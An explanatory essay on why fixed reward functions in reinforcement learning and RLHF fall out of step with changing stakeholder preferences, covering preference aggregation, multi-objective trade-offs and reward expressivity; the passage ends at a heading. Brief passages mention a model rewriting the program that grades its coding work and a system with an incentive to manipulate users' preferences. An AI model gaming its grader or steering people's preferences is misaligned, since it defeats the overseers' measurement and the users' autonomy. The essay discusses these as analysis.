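# Changing stakeholder preferences and the limits of fixed reward functions in AI

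## Reward functions, stakeholders and the argument in outline

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called a reward, and training changes the system so that it collects more reward in future. Developers either write the rule that produces the number or train a second model to produce it. In both cases, they want the reward to be high for behaviour that people like. Engineers use the method for robots, and AI companies use it in the later stages of training the language models behind chatbots.

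One worry about the method is that the reward can become outdated. Developers decide at a particular time what the reward should measure, usually with particular people in mind. Circumstances, laws and social values then change, and the system starts to affect people whom nobody consulted. If the reward stays the same, the system may keep doing what somebody wanted several years earlier.

### A delivery robot and its reward

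A robot carries parcels along a pavement. Customers want it to arrive quickly, and pedestrians want it to be considerate. Reinforcement learning describes the robot's task with a few terms. The *state* is the situation at one instant, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving and who is nearby. An *action* is what it does next, such as braking or turning left. The *policy* is the system's way of choosing an action in each state, and in modern robots it is usually a neural network. After each action, the system receives a *reward*, which is a score for that step.

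Training aims at the cumulative reward over the whole trip, called the return, not just the next reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the return as G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A policy can therefore learn to accept a small loss now, such as waiting for someone to cross, to avoid a large one later.

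The rule that assigns the scores is the reward function. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) gives one in full. Its robot is a small indoor machine that carries no parcels, but it faces the same problem. Every 0.15 seconds the policy takes in recent laser scans, the direction of the goal and the robot's own speed, and it outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. The robot earns points for getting closer to the goal. It loses 0.02 points at each time step, a penalty that driving at full speed cancels. It also loses points for coming within half a metre of a pedestrian, twice as many at top speed as at a standstill. When somebody is less than 1.5 metres away in the zone ahead, it earns points for stopping and loses points for driving on. Larger penalties apply at the end of the trip: 50 points for driving into a pedestrian in plain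 view, 30 for hitting a wall or obstacle, 9 for running out of time, and only 3.5 if, say, a pedestrian walks into the robot after it has stopped.

These numbers set the trade-offs between objectives. A three-second wait takes 20 time steps and so loses 0.4 points, while hitting a visible pedestrian loses 50. On those two terms alone, waiting gives a higher expected reward whenever it lowers the chance of a collision by more than 0.8 percentage points. This threshold follows from the weights and was not set separately. Vaglio and colleagues chose the weights in preliminary training runs, aiming to keep the terms comparable in size. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) penalises hitting a person ten times as heavily as hitting an object, whereas Vaglio and colleagues' ratio is 50 to 30. Both reward functions use *scalarisation*,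 which combines several objectives into a single number, called a scalar reward.

### Learning the reward from human comparisons

A formula of this kind is hard to write for a robot and almost impossible to write for a good answer to an open question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids the need for one by learning the reward from people's choices. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements, typically by asking a person which of two answers to the same request is better, and fit a *reward model* that predicts those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

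The second step needs a bridge from choices to scores, because people say "A is better than B" and do not say "A is worth 3.7". The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts any difference z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. During training, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is about 0.31 if the model scored that answer one point ahead, and about 1.31 if it scored it one point behind. Over many thousands of comparisons, this pushes the scores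 towards an order that matches the choices as well as a single scale can. The match may be imperfect because a single scale forces everything into one ranking, while, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) illustrates, somebody may prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples.

In the third step, the language model is the policy, the request is the state and the complete answer is the action. The whole answer normally gets one score, with no discounting. Developers also subtract from this score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty limits how far training can optimize the model for a score that only approximates what people want.

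Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. The reward is implicit in how much more probable an answer has become than under that copy, and the method still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula.

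RLHF is now one part of a longer process that, in Lambert's account, also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the latter, a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. RLHF covers style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Changing tastes therefore matter most for RLHF, since the correct answer to a mathematical problem doesn't change.

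### Preferences, values, norms and laws

People want things from an AI system at several levels of abstraction, which writers on the subject often confuse. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found "values", "goals" and "preferences" used interchangeably. They propose separating the terms by how abstract they are. Values, such as consideration for others, safety and honesty, are the most general. In a particular setting, values give rise to goals. Preferences are priorities between concrete options, given those values and goals. Two pedestrians may both value consideration, but one may prefer a robot to stop abruptly and the other may prefer it to steer smoothly around them.

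McKinlay and colleagues treat norms as representations of values that a group shares. A norm is typically an expectation about conduct, such as which side to pass on, and engineers can write it directly into a reward function. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, a 2026 paper on robots among pedestrians, subtracts 0.25 points from the reward when the robot fails to keep to the left of the people it meets, and defines a matching penalty for places where people keep right.

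A law differs from a norm in that a public authority enacts it, can enforce it and can change it on a fixed date. One example for a delivery robot is a speed limit. The simulated robots in *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) travel at 5 km/h, which the study treats as their limit. A law like this need not be part of the reward, because engineers can cap the robot's speed directly, but someone then has to update the cap when the law changes.

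In reinforcement learning, "value" is a technical term for an estimate of future reward, but the word also has an ethical sense. Lambert complains that papers on RLHF use both senses without always specifying which one applies. The argument about changing values concerns the ethical sense.

For each of the four levels, we can ask whose it is. A *stakeholder* is anyone who uses a system, answers for it or feels its effects. The delivery robot's stakeholders include the customer, the operating company, the town council and the pedestrian who ordered nothing but has to share the pavement. McKinlay and colleagues found that the research literature concentrates on developers and users, groups that don't include the pedestrian.

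### Three timescales of change

McKinlay and colleagues also sort the causes of change by speed. The fastest is a change of *context*, the circumstances of a decision that affect which outcome people prefer. It can happen between one decision and the next. Their example is a social care robot that may need to treat a patient very differently from a care professional or a family member. If the patient is in one room and the relative in the next, the robot has to switch in the time it takes to move between them. Only the way people's values apply has changed in those few seconds, not the values themselves.

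The set of stakeholders and their goals changes more slowly. New people come into contact with a system, others leave, and those who stay change their minds. McKinlay and colleagues describe a social media user who at first wants entertainment, and later wants to click less carelessly and look after their mental health. The recommendations that met the first goal do not suit the second, even if the platform and its content stay the same. Keeping up would require regular checks on what stakeholders want. McKinlay and colleagues leave open how often, and note that such checks take up people's attention and reduce their privacy.

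McKinlay and colleagues expect the values of society at large to change most slowly, over years, decades or centuries. Their example is duelling, which was once the proper response to an insult to a man's honour and is now forbidden in many countries. People still understand honour as a value, but they act on it differently. For change on this scale, McKinlay and colleagues recommend that organisations keep their AI systems easy to modify or replace. A system too deeply embedded to remove could contribute to *value lock-in*, in which AI keeps in place values that people would otherwise have left behind.

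The scheme comes from a thematic reading of other people's papers. Its examples are illustrations, and McKinlay and colleagues did not measure how fast any of these things change. Laws also fit the scheme awkwardly, since a new speed limit takes effect overnight while attitudes to robots on pavements might take twenty years to shift.

### The argument in four steps

In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) briefly make the case against fixed rewards. They write that methods such as RLHF settle on one static solution, which leaves no room for differences between users and contexts and may go out of date as preferences change. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

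1. A reward function encodes one set of trade-offs between the things people care about.
2. The trade-offs people want vary with the context, the rules in force, social values and the set of stakeholders.
3. Optimisation fits the policy to the reward. It does not revise the reward.
4. Therefore, as these conditions change, the system's behaviour and people's wishes come apart.

The first premise covers learned rewards as well as hand-written ones. A price list like Vaglio and colleagues' makes its trade-offs explicit. A reward model also contains trade-offs, but they come from whoever made the comparisons, at the time they made them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes the common practice as relying on static snapshots of preferences, often pooling different people's judgements into a single signal.

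The second premise is that the exchange rate itself changes in ways the formula leaves out. A *fixed reward function* is one that nobody revises once training or deployment has begun, but it can still give different scores in different situations. For example, the yielding term in Vaglio and colleagues' reward is zero on an empty floor and matters a great deal in a crowd. Showing that the best action depends on the situation therefore doesn't establish the premise, since every reward function allows for that. One form of change that would is *preference drift*, where people come to want something different in the same situation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) names cultural drift, generational turnover and abrupt shifts in the environment as ways that values change.

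The third premise is that any revision of the reward has to come from outside the optimisation. Reinforcement learning developed around problems with stable rewards. Lambert points out that the theory assigns a fixed reward to a given state and action, whereas human preferences keep drifting with experience. An optimiser uses the reward to compare possible policies, but nothing in that search checks whether the reward still matches what anybody wants. People can check, and can then change the reward or train again. Lambert notes that the published reports on early versions of Claude and on Llama 2 describe several rounds of RLHF.

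The conclusion describes an *outdated reward*, one that no longer ranks behaviours as the relevant people now would. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes an outdated reward from one that a system exploits, as when a model on a coding task can rewrite the program that grades its work. A system can exploit a reward that everyone has just approved, but a reward becomes outdated only when something in the world changes. If a town lowers its speed limit for delivery robots and nobody updates the reward or the cap, the robots will keep driving at the old speed, as their designers originally intended.

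## How a single number encodes one set of trade-offs

The delivery robot's designers can score speed and consideration separately, but ordinary reinforcement learning maximises one number. Designers usually compute that number as a weighted sum, multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses positive weights that sum to 1. Each weight is the amount that one unit of its objective adds to the total. The weights therefore determine how much extra speed makes up for losing one unit of consideration, and that amount is the same on every trip unless the designers write exceptions into the formula.

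### Three policies and a weighted sum

Suppose the robot could learn any of three policies, with these returns for speed and consideration:

- A (10, 0) hurries and never gives way.
- B (4, 4) gives way at busy spots and hurries elsewhere.
- C (0, 10) gives way to everybody and arrives very late.

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three policies meet this definition. Replacing B with A, for instance, gains six points of speed but loses four of consideration.

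If speed has weight w and consideration has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w for A, 4 for B and 10(1 − w) for C. Since w and 1 − w cannot both be below 0.5, either A or C always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects B. The robot hurries (A) when w is above 0.5 and gives way to everybody (C) when w is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, A and C tie. Raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore switches the robot from the most considerate option to the least considerate.

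On a graph with speed on one axis and consideration on the other, the straight line from A to C passes through (5, 5), and B lies inside it. If B returned (6, 6) instead, it would score highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe the general case, in which the Pareto-optimal policies form a front and no linear weighting favours those in its concave, inward-curving parts. A weighted sum can therefore select some compromises but not others, and designers rarely know which before training.

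The operator could get around this by tossing a coin before each trip to choose between A and C, which averages (5, 5) and beats B on both objectives. Once random mixtures are allowed, B is no longer Pareto-optimal. Hayes and colleagues say that whether the mixture is better depends on whether people care about the average over many trips or about each trip separately. Suppose a trip is only as good as the lower of its two scores. Every trip under B is then worth 4, while every trip under the coin toss is worth 0, because each one is either all speed or all consideration. A pedestrian whom the robot pushes past on one trip doesn't benefit from its consideration on another. Hayes and colleagues give the example of medical patients, who would probably object to a doctor picking their treatment at random.

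"The lower of the two scores" is itself a single number, so a non-linear scalarisation can select B. But this number can't be split into a fixed reward for each step, because one more considerate act raises it only if consideration is the lower total so far. This is a problem for most reinforcement learning algorithms, which rely on adding up rewards step by step. Engineers can solve it by including the running totals in the state. A designer who already knew that B was the goal could also reward the actions that B takes. The example therefore shows a limit of weighted sums of these two objectives, not of scalar rewards in general.

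Designers seldom know the target policy, so they set some weights, train, look at the behaviour and adjust, as Vaglio and colleagues did for their indoor robot. Hayes and colleagues object that this search stops at the first acceptable result and leaves engineers to guess at trade-offs that someone else should decide, such as a government running a reservoir. Their evidence includes two studies of the same task, engaging a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second compared policies from several ways of combining the objectives, and some of these policies beat those from the first study. This is only one engineering problem, but it shows that designers who stop at an acceptable result can miss a better trade-off.

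### Priorities that allow no exchange

Some people would refuse to give up any amount of their most important objective for gains on another. A *lexicographic* rule compares policies on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. With consideration first, the order is C, B, A. A weighted sum with w = 0.3 gives the same order, with scores of 7, 4 and 3. For any finite list of policies, a heavy enough weight on the top objective reproduces the lexicographic order.

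A weighted sum cannot reproduce a lexicographic order, which puts consideration strictly before speed, when both vary continuously. Whatever the weights, a gain in speed can outweigh a small enough loss of consideration. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no scalar value of any kind can represent a lexicographic order in general. Each level of consideration would need its own interval on the number line to hold all the speeds possible at that level, and a continuous range of levels needs more separate intervals than the line can hold.

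It is less clear how much this matters for a real robot. Vaglio and colleagues' reward gives a collision a finite penalty, so waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk enough. A rule that put avoiding collisions strictly first would make the robot wait for any reduction in risk, however tiny, so it might never leave the depot. Most people who say that safety comes first probably want a very large penalty for collisions, which a scalar reward can express.

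### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) at the AI laboratory DeepMind propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a single number, the reward, in a rich environment. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. In a complex enough world, even a reward of one point per round pebble collected might lead an agent to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues discuss conflicting objectives only briefly. They write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they treat multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions don't usually generalise.

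Richard Sutton, one of the four, had put it more bluntly. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) recall him saying after their 2015 talk that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar rewards are the special case, since a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one, but a method for one reward does not necessarily handle several. They add the two limits already described, on concave fronts and lexicographic priorities. They also argue from biology that the human brain's exchange rate between food, drink and other goods shifts with hunger and thirst. This argument is weaker than the others, since a scalar reward whose formula included hunger could shift in the same way.

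An agent that receives only the total score cannot tell how much of it came from speed and how much from consideration. With equal weights, for example, policies A and C both score 5. If the town then decides that consideration should count double, the robot has to learn again from new rewards. An agent that receives both scores can learn about each, including the one that currently counts for little, and adjust almost immediately when the weights change. Separate scores also make mistakes easier to diagnose. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, someone asks why a robot smashed a vase. With a single value, the answer is that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate objectives, the answer could be that swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and the owner can then say whether avoiding that risk justified breaking the vase.

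The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues make a claim about abilities, which they expect to emerge under many different rewards. If they are right, the delivery robot could become equally skilled under weights that favour A and under weights that favour C, so its skill would not show which weights the town wanted. Vamplew and colleagues are mostly concerned with which trade-offs people want. They accept that a scalar reward could be enough for some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but they doubt that people can specify the right trade-offs "in one go", and they expect priorities to change during a long deployment.

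Silver and colleagues' framework allows for such changes because the reward can come from people while the system runs, through thumbs-up ratings or questionnaires. This reward is a single number at each step, but it can change as people's opinions change.

### Which goals a reward can express

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is a separate claim. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They then ask when a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the latest observation and action, ranks everything in the same order. It does so if and only if the preferences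 satisfy five axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: mixing both options with the same chance of a third does not change which one is better.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event.

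The first four axioms are the classical ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They are enough to guarantee a scalar reward, but computing it may require remembering everything that has happened. The fifth axiom removes that requirement. The theorem has a computer-checked proof.

The result also supports the premise that a reward encodes one set of trade-offs. A Markov reward and its discount factors together determine a complete ranking of histories. Conversely, a set of preferences determines the reward up to a positive scale factor; doubling every score, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged. Two people who would rank histories differently therefore need different rewards or different discounting.

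Reasonable goals can break the axioms. The strict collision rule breaks continuity, because any lottery with some chance of a collision is worse than a slow, safe trip. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question completeness, since some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice have no common measure.

Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can break independence. Suppose a town wants the fastest robot deliveries that average at most one near miss per hundred trips. Policy P causes one per hundred and a faster policy, Q, causes two, so the town prefers P. Now suppose the robot spends half its trips on a third policy that causes none. Using Q for the other half keeps the average within the limit and is faster than using P, so the town now prefers the mixture with Q. These preferences aren't irrational in the everyday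 sense, but no scalar reward represents them.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. Similarly, suppose the delivery robot meets people at two points, and the town doesn't mind which side it passes them on as long as it uses the same side both times. Let the rewards be l₁ and r₁ for passing left or right at the first point, and l₂ and r₂ at the second. The two consistent policies score l₁ + l₂ and r₁ + r₂, and the two inconsistent ones score l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + l₂. The scores in each pair add up to the same total, so no choice of rewards makes both consistent policies beat both inconsistent ones.

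Such cases also occur among randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, and ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets grew as the policies within a set became more different. It is unknown how often this happens with tasks that people care about, since few of them look like a random set of policies.

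One remedy for the consistency task is to let the state record which side the robot chose last time, so that the reward can favor repeating it. The other is to use several rewards with a threshold for each. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that this second remedy works for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided that no unacceptable policy behaves identically to an acceptable one in practice. Suppose the robot gets one point for passing left at the first place and one for passing right at the second. Consistent policies score exactly 1 and inconsistent ones score 0 or 2, so requiring a score of at least 1 and at most 1 selects only the consistent policies. Miura's method expresses these two limits as lower bounds on two rewards, one the negative of the other.

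### Limits of scalars and limits of fixedness

A list of rewards, or *vector reward*, can express trade-offs that a scalar can't. But Miura's rewards and thresholds can stay unchanged for ten years just as a scalar can, so they also need revising when preferences change.

| Problem | Does a fixed vector reward help? | Does revising a scalar reward help? |
|---|---|---|
| No weighted sum selects B | Yes, with a rule such as "maximise the lower score" | Not by changing the weights |
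| The robot should pass everyone on the same side | Yes, with thresholds | Only if the state also records the last choice |
| People who wanted A now want C | No, if the rule for combining the scores is also fixed | Yes |
| An objective that nobody scored now matters | No | Yes |

Bowling and colleagues' theorem concerns only what a scalar reward can express. A person's preferences may satisfy all five axioms both today and next year, but if they change in between, they require two different rewards. Critics of fixed rewards therefore can't base their case on the limits of scalars, and a proof that scalars can express every sensible goal would not refute it.

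For the third row, separate scores still help in practice because an agent can store several policies and switch between them when the weights change. They don't help with the fourth row. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic system that treats pollution across a city as one objective, until somebody maps the results and finds high levels around a school. The designers then have to split that objective in two, because reweighting the existing objectives wouldn't fix the problem.

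Even when nobody's wishes change, one fixed reward may not be enough. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a reward that expresses it in each of several environments separately, but no single reward that expresses it in all of them. A designer who wants the same behavior in two towns may therefore need two rewards. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan attribute part of the difficulty to the field's habit of treating learning as a search that ends once the agent finds a solution. They would rather treat it as continual adaptation.

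### Pooled judgements and the Borda count

A reward model has no visible weights, and it is usually trained on comparisons from many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) asked what single ranking results when those people disagree. They call anything that affects the comparisons but is not an input to the reward model *hidden context*, such as who made each comparison. They prove that when there is hidden context, the standard method, based on the Bradley-Terry formula, ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to each alternative.

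Suppose 51 of 100 annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. The usual Borda count gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. A gets 51 × 2 = 102 points, B gets 51 + 49 × 2 = 149, and C gets 49. B wins, although a majority prefers A to both B and C.

The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for these comparisons put B about 0.7 points above A, and A about 0.8 above C. They therefore predict that people choose B over A 67% of the time, when the true figure is 49%. The fit matches each answer's predicted total wins to its actual total, and B beats C so often that its score has to be high. A single scale cannot record that B's wins come mostly from comparisons with C.

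B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and forty-nine people rank A last. But B won because of the fitting procedure, and a different procedure would have produced a different result. The result also depends on which answers are in the data. Without C, A beats B by 51 to 49. Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the fifty-one who rank A first pretend to prefer C to B, the totals become 102 for A, 98 for B and 100 for C, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore warn that annotators have a reason to misreport their preferences.

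Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' judgements. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If, say, 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain twenty, mentioning it brings an average benefit of 3.2 units per user, but most comparisons go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone, though the standard method ranks options correctly when the disagreement is random noise of the same kind for every option. The researchers also note that giving more weight to the strongest feelings could be dangerous in other cases.

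The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to fit any scores. Real RLHF datasets meet none of these conditions exactly, so the Borda count is an idealised description. But Siththaranjan and colleagues found the same kind of blending in an experiment on a public Anthropic dataset, in which annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer in 52.4% of cases, one trained on the harmlessness half in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. That last rate resulted from pooling two sets of instructions in roughly equal amounts, rather than from anyone's decision.

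Their remedy predicts a spread of scores for each answer and penalises answers on which the implied judgements diverge. The best version cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Other designers avoid the single ranking. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) cites the Borda result as a reason not to fit one reward to judgements from many cultures about who should get humanitarian aid first, and uses eight sets of weights instead. So far Nowak has trained the model only on simulated people.

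The date can also be a hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention annotators whose preferences vary with the day of the week or the month, while the reward model's input doesn't include when they answered. In a dataset collected over several years, comparisons from before and after a change of mind likewise go into one set of scores, and old comparisons count as much as new ones.

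## Preferences that depend on the situation

A person who asks a chatbot how to treat a burn wants two sentences if they have just spilled hot oil on their hand, but a full explanation if they are reading about first aid at leisure. Their values are the same in both cases, and only the context differs. Preference drift would mean that the same person, in the same kind of emergency, had come to want the full explanation.

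Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgement is *basic* if the person making it means it to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and *non-basic* otherwise. They suspect that most of the comparisons people make for RLHF are non-basic. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the reader is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the reader lives. Annotators often have to guess these details, which may help explain why two of them can agree on as few as 65% of comparisons.

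Whether a change in what someone wants counts as context or drift depends partly on what the designer records. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want an assistant to serve another one. This is a change of context if hunger is one of the system's inputs; otherwise, the person seems to have changed their mind about breakfast. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that current methods of learning rewards mix up hunger, moods and beliefs with preferences. They think a full stomach or a new piece of information should generally not count as a change in the reward.

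### A reward with the date as an input

If hunger can be an input, so can anything else. This raises a serious objection to the argument about outdated rewards, because a function that takes changing circumstances as inputs can stay up to date without being revised. An ordinary reward r(x, a) scores action a in situation x, and a designer can add the context c and the date t to get r(x, a, c, t). For the question about burns, this function could score the short answer higher in an emergency and the long one higher when there is no rush. For the delivery robot, if the town has already announced the new limit, the function could penalise speeds above 5 km/h until the end of 2027 and above 4 km/h from then on.

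The objection is formally right. Suppose that for every context and date there is a fact about how the relevant people would score each action, and let r(x, a, c, t) be that score. This function is fixed because it covers all dates from the start, and by definition it always agrees with those people.

Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for people who change their minds while a system is running. They assume somebody has already chosen a rule for grading whole histories, including any changes of mind. They put everything that has happened so far into the state, set the reward to zero at every step except the last, and use the history's grade as the final reward. A policy maximises this fixed reward function exactly when it is best under the chosen rule.

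The argument against fixed rewards therefore applies only when people's preferences change in a way that the reward's inputs don't capture or its formula handles wrongly. Whether this happens depends on what designers can foresee and what the system can observe.

### Unforeseen contexts, future dates and hidden facts

Designers don't know every relevant context in advance. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) use the example of a drone that monitors the environment. Law and safety rules set hard limits on where it can fly. Within those limits, it has to balance collecting good data against disturbing wildlife and intruding on the privacy of people living nearby. The acceptable level of disturbance may depend on the season, the place, local feeling and current conservation priorities. Autili and colleagues conclude that designers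 should specify how the drone will gather and update people's preferences while it operates, instead of settling those preferences beforehand.

The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment. Part of its example is easy to handle because the season is an obvious input. Local feeling is harder, because a designer would have to know years ahead how to measure it and how each possible level should change the flight path.

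The date raises a different difficulty. A reward model trained on comparisons up to the end of 2026 can accept "2030" as an input, but it has no comparisons from 2030. Two functions that agree on every date up to the end of 2026 and disagree afterwards fit the data equally well. Designers can extrapolate changes that repeat, such as seasons, and write in announced changes, such as the speed limit, but neither method helps with a change that nobody expected.

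A system may have no information about which situation a user is in. The person with the burnt hand and the Sunday reader may type the same words, and a reward function that depends only on those words cannot rank the short answer first for one and second for the other. If the training data include both kinds of reader without labelling them, the reward model blends their judgements, as in the Borda count result. A chatbot could ask which situation applies, but asking would delay help in an emergency.

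A defender of fixed rewards could argue that these problems all come from missing information, which better sensors and more data would reduce. That is often true for hidden facts, since a user in a hurry can simply type "quickly, please". It is less true for future dates, because nobody can collect the missing comparisons until those dates arrive.

### Which of a person's preferences should count

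Carroll and colleagues have a further reply that applies even if the system has perfect information. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food.

Suppose the assistant can read Alice's mental state perfectly and the reward function takes that state as an input. The function still needs a score for ordering the food. The score should be high if it is based on what Alice wants now, and low if it is based on what she wanted when she gave the instruction. The extra input records that she has changed her mind, but it doesn't determine which of the two preferences the assistant should follow.

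A natural choice is to score each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues treat this as only one possible stance and object that it can give a system an incentive to influence those preferences. Their proof that a static reward always exists doesn't settle the choice either, because it assumes somebody has already decided how to grade the whole history. The objection from added inputs therefore shows that a fixed reward can represent any answer to Alice's case, but not which answer to choose.

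*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that aligning a system with one person's learned reward assumes preferences that are static, complete and independent of both context and other people. It recommends keeping reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. A general assistant, it argues, should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by the stakeholders. Such an assistant might remind Alice of her earlier request and then do what she now asks. But people can disagree about what a good assistant would do here, and their view of the role can also change.

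### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A *complete contract* would state what each party owes in every possible state of the world, and real contracts don't come close. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons:

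| Why contracts have gaps | The equivalent for rewards |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Designers don't foresee every side effect |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | Engineering and design cost money |
| A court can't verify some facts | Known methods can't learn some rewards |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward |

The last row describes a gap that people leave on purpose. Two firms that expect to know more next year may do better to leave a contract term open than to guess at it now. The comparison therefore supports planning from the start to revise the reward function, even when designers could write a more detailed one today.

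Contracts work even though they are incomplete because courts and social norms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. After deployment, a vase stands in its path. The reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid per box would walk around it. Courts would treat care for the client's property as an implied term of the contract, and the worker knows they could lose money, their reputation or their job if they broke the vase.

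Adding a penalty for broken vases would solve only this case. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those injured people, who believe that breaking it would harm their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that the worker, unlike the robot, can predict which actions the community will punish. They want AI systems to make such predictions and to count the community's disapproval against an action.

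The comparison is imperfect because fines and dismissal affect workers' own interests, and such penalties are difficult to transfer to a machine. Designers would have to build the penalty into the reward, for instance by subtracting ten points for any action that the community would now condemn. The wording of this rule could stay the same for decades while the actions it penalised changed with the community's views. It is probably the best version of a fixed reward, because nobody has to list the contexts in advance, but it depends entirely on how well the system predicts the community's judgement.

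*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the same view to chatbots. A reward learned from annotators reflects the scenarios they saw. Even a clear-sounding term such as "no harmful bias" has gaps, since what counts as harmful or as bias depends on context. A chatbot unaware of local norms might suggest going to a bar in a region that prohibits alcohol.

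### How well language models predict norms

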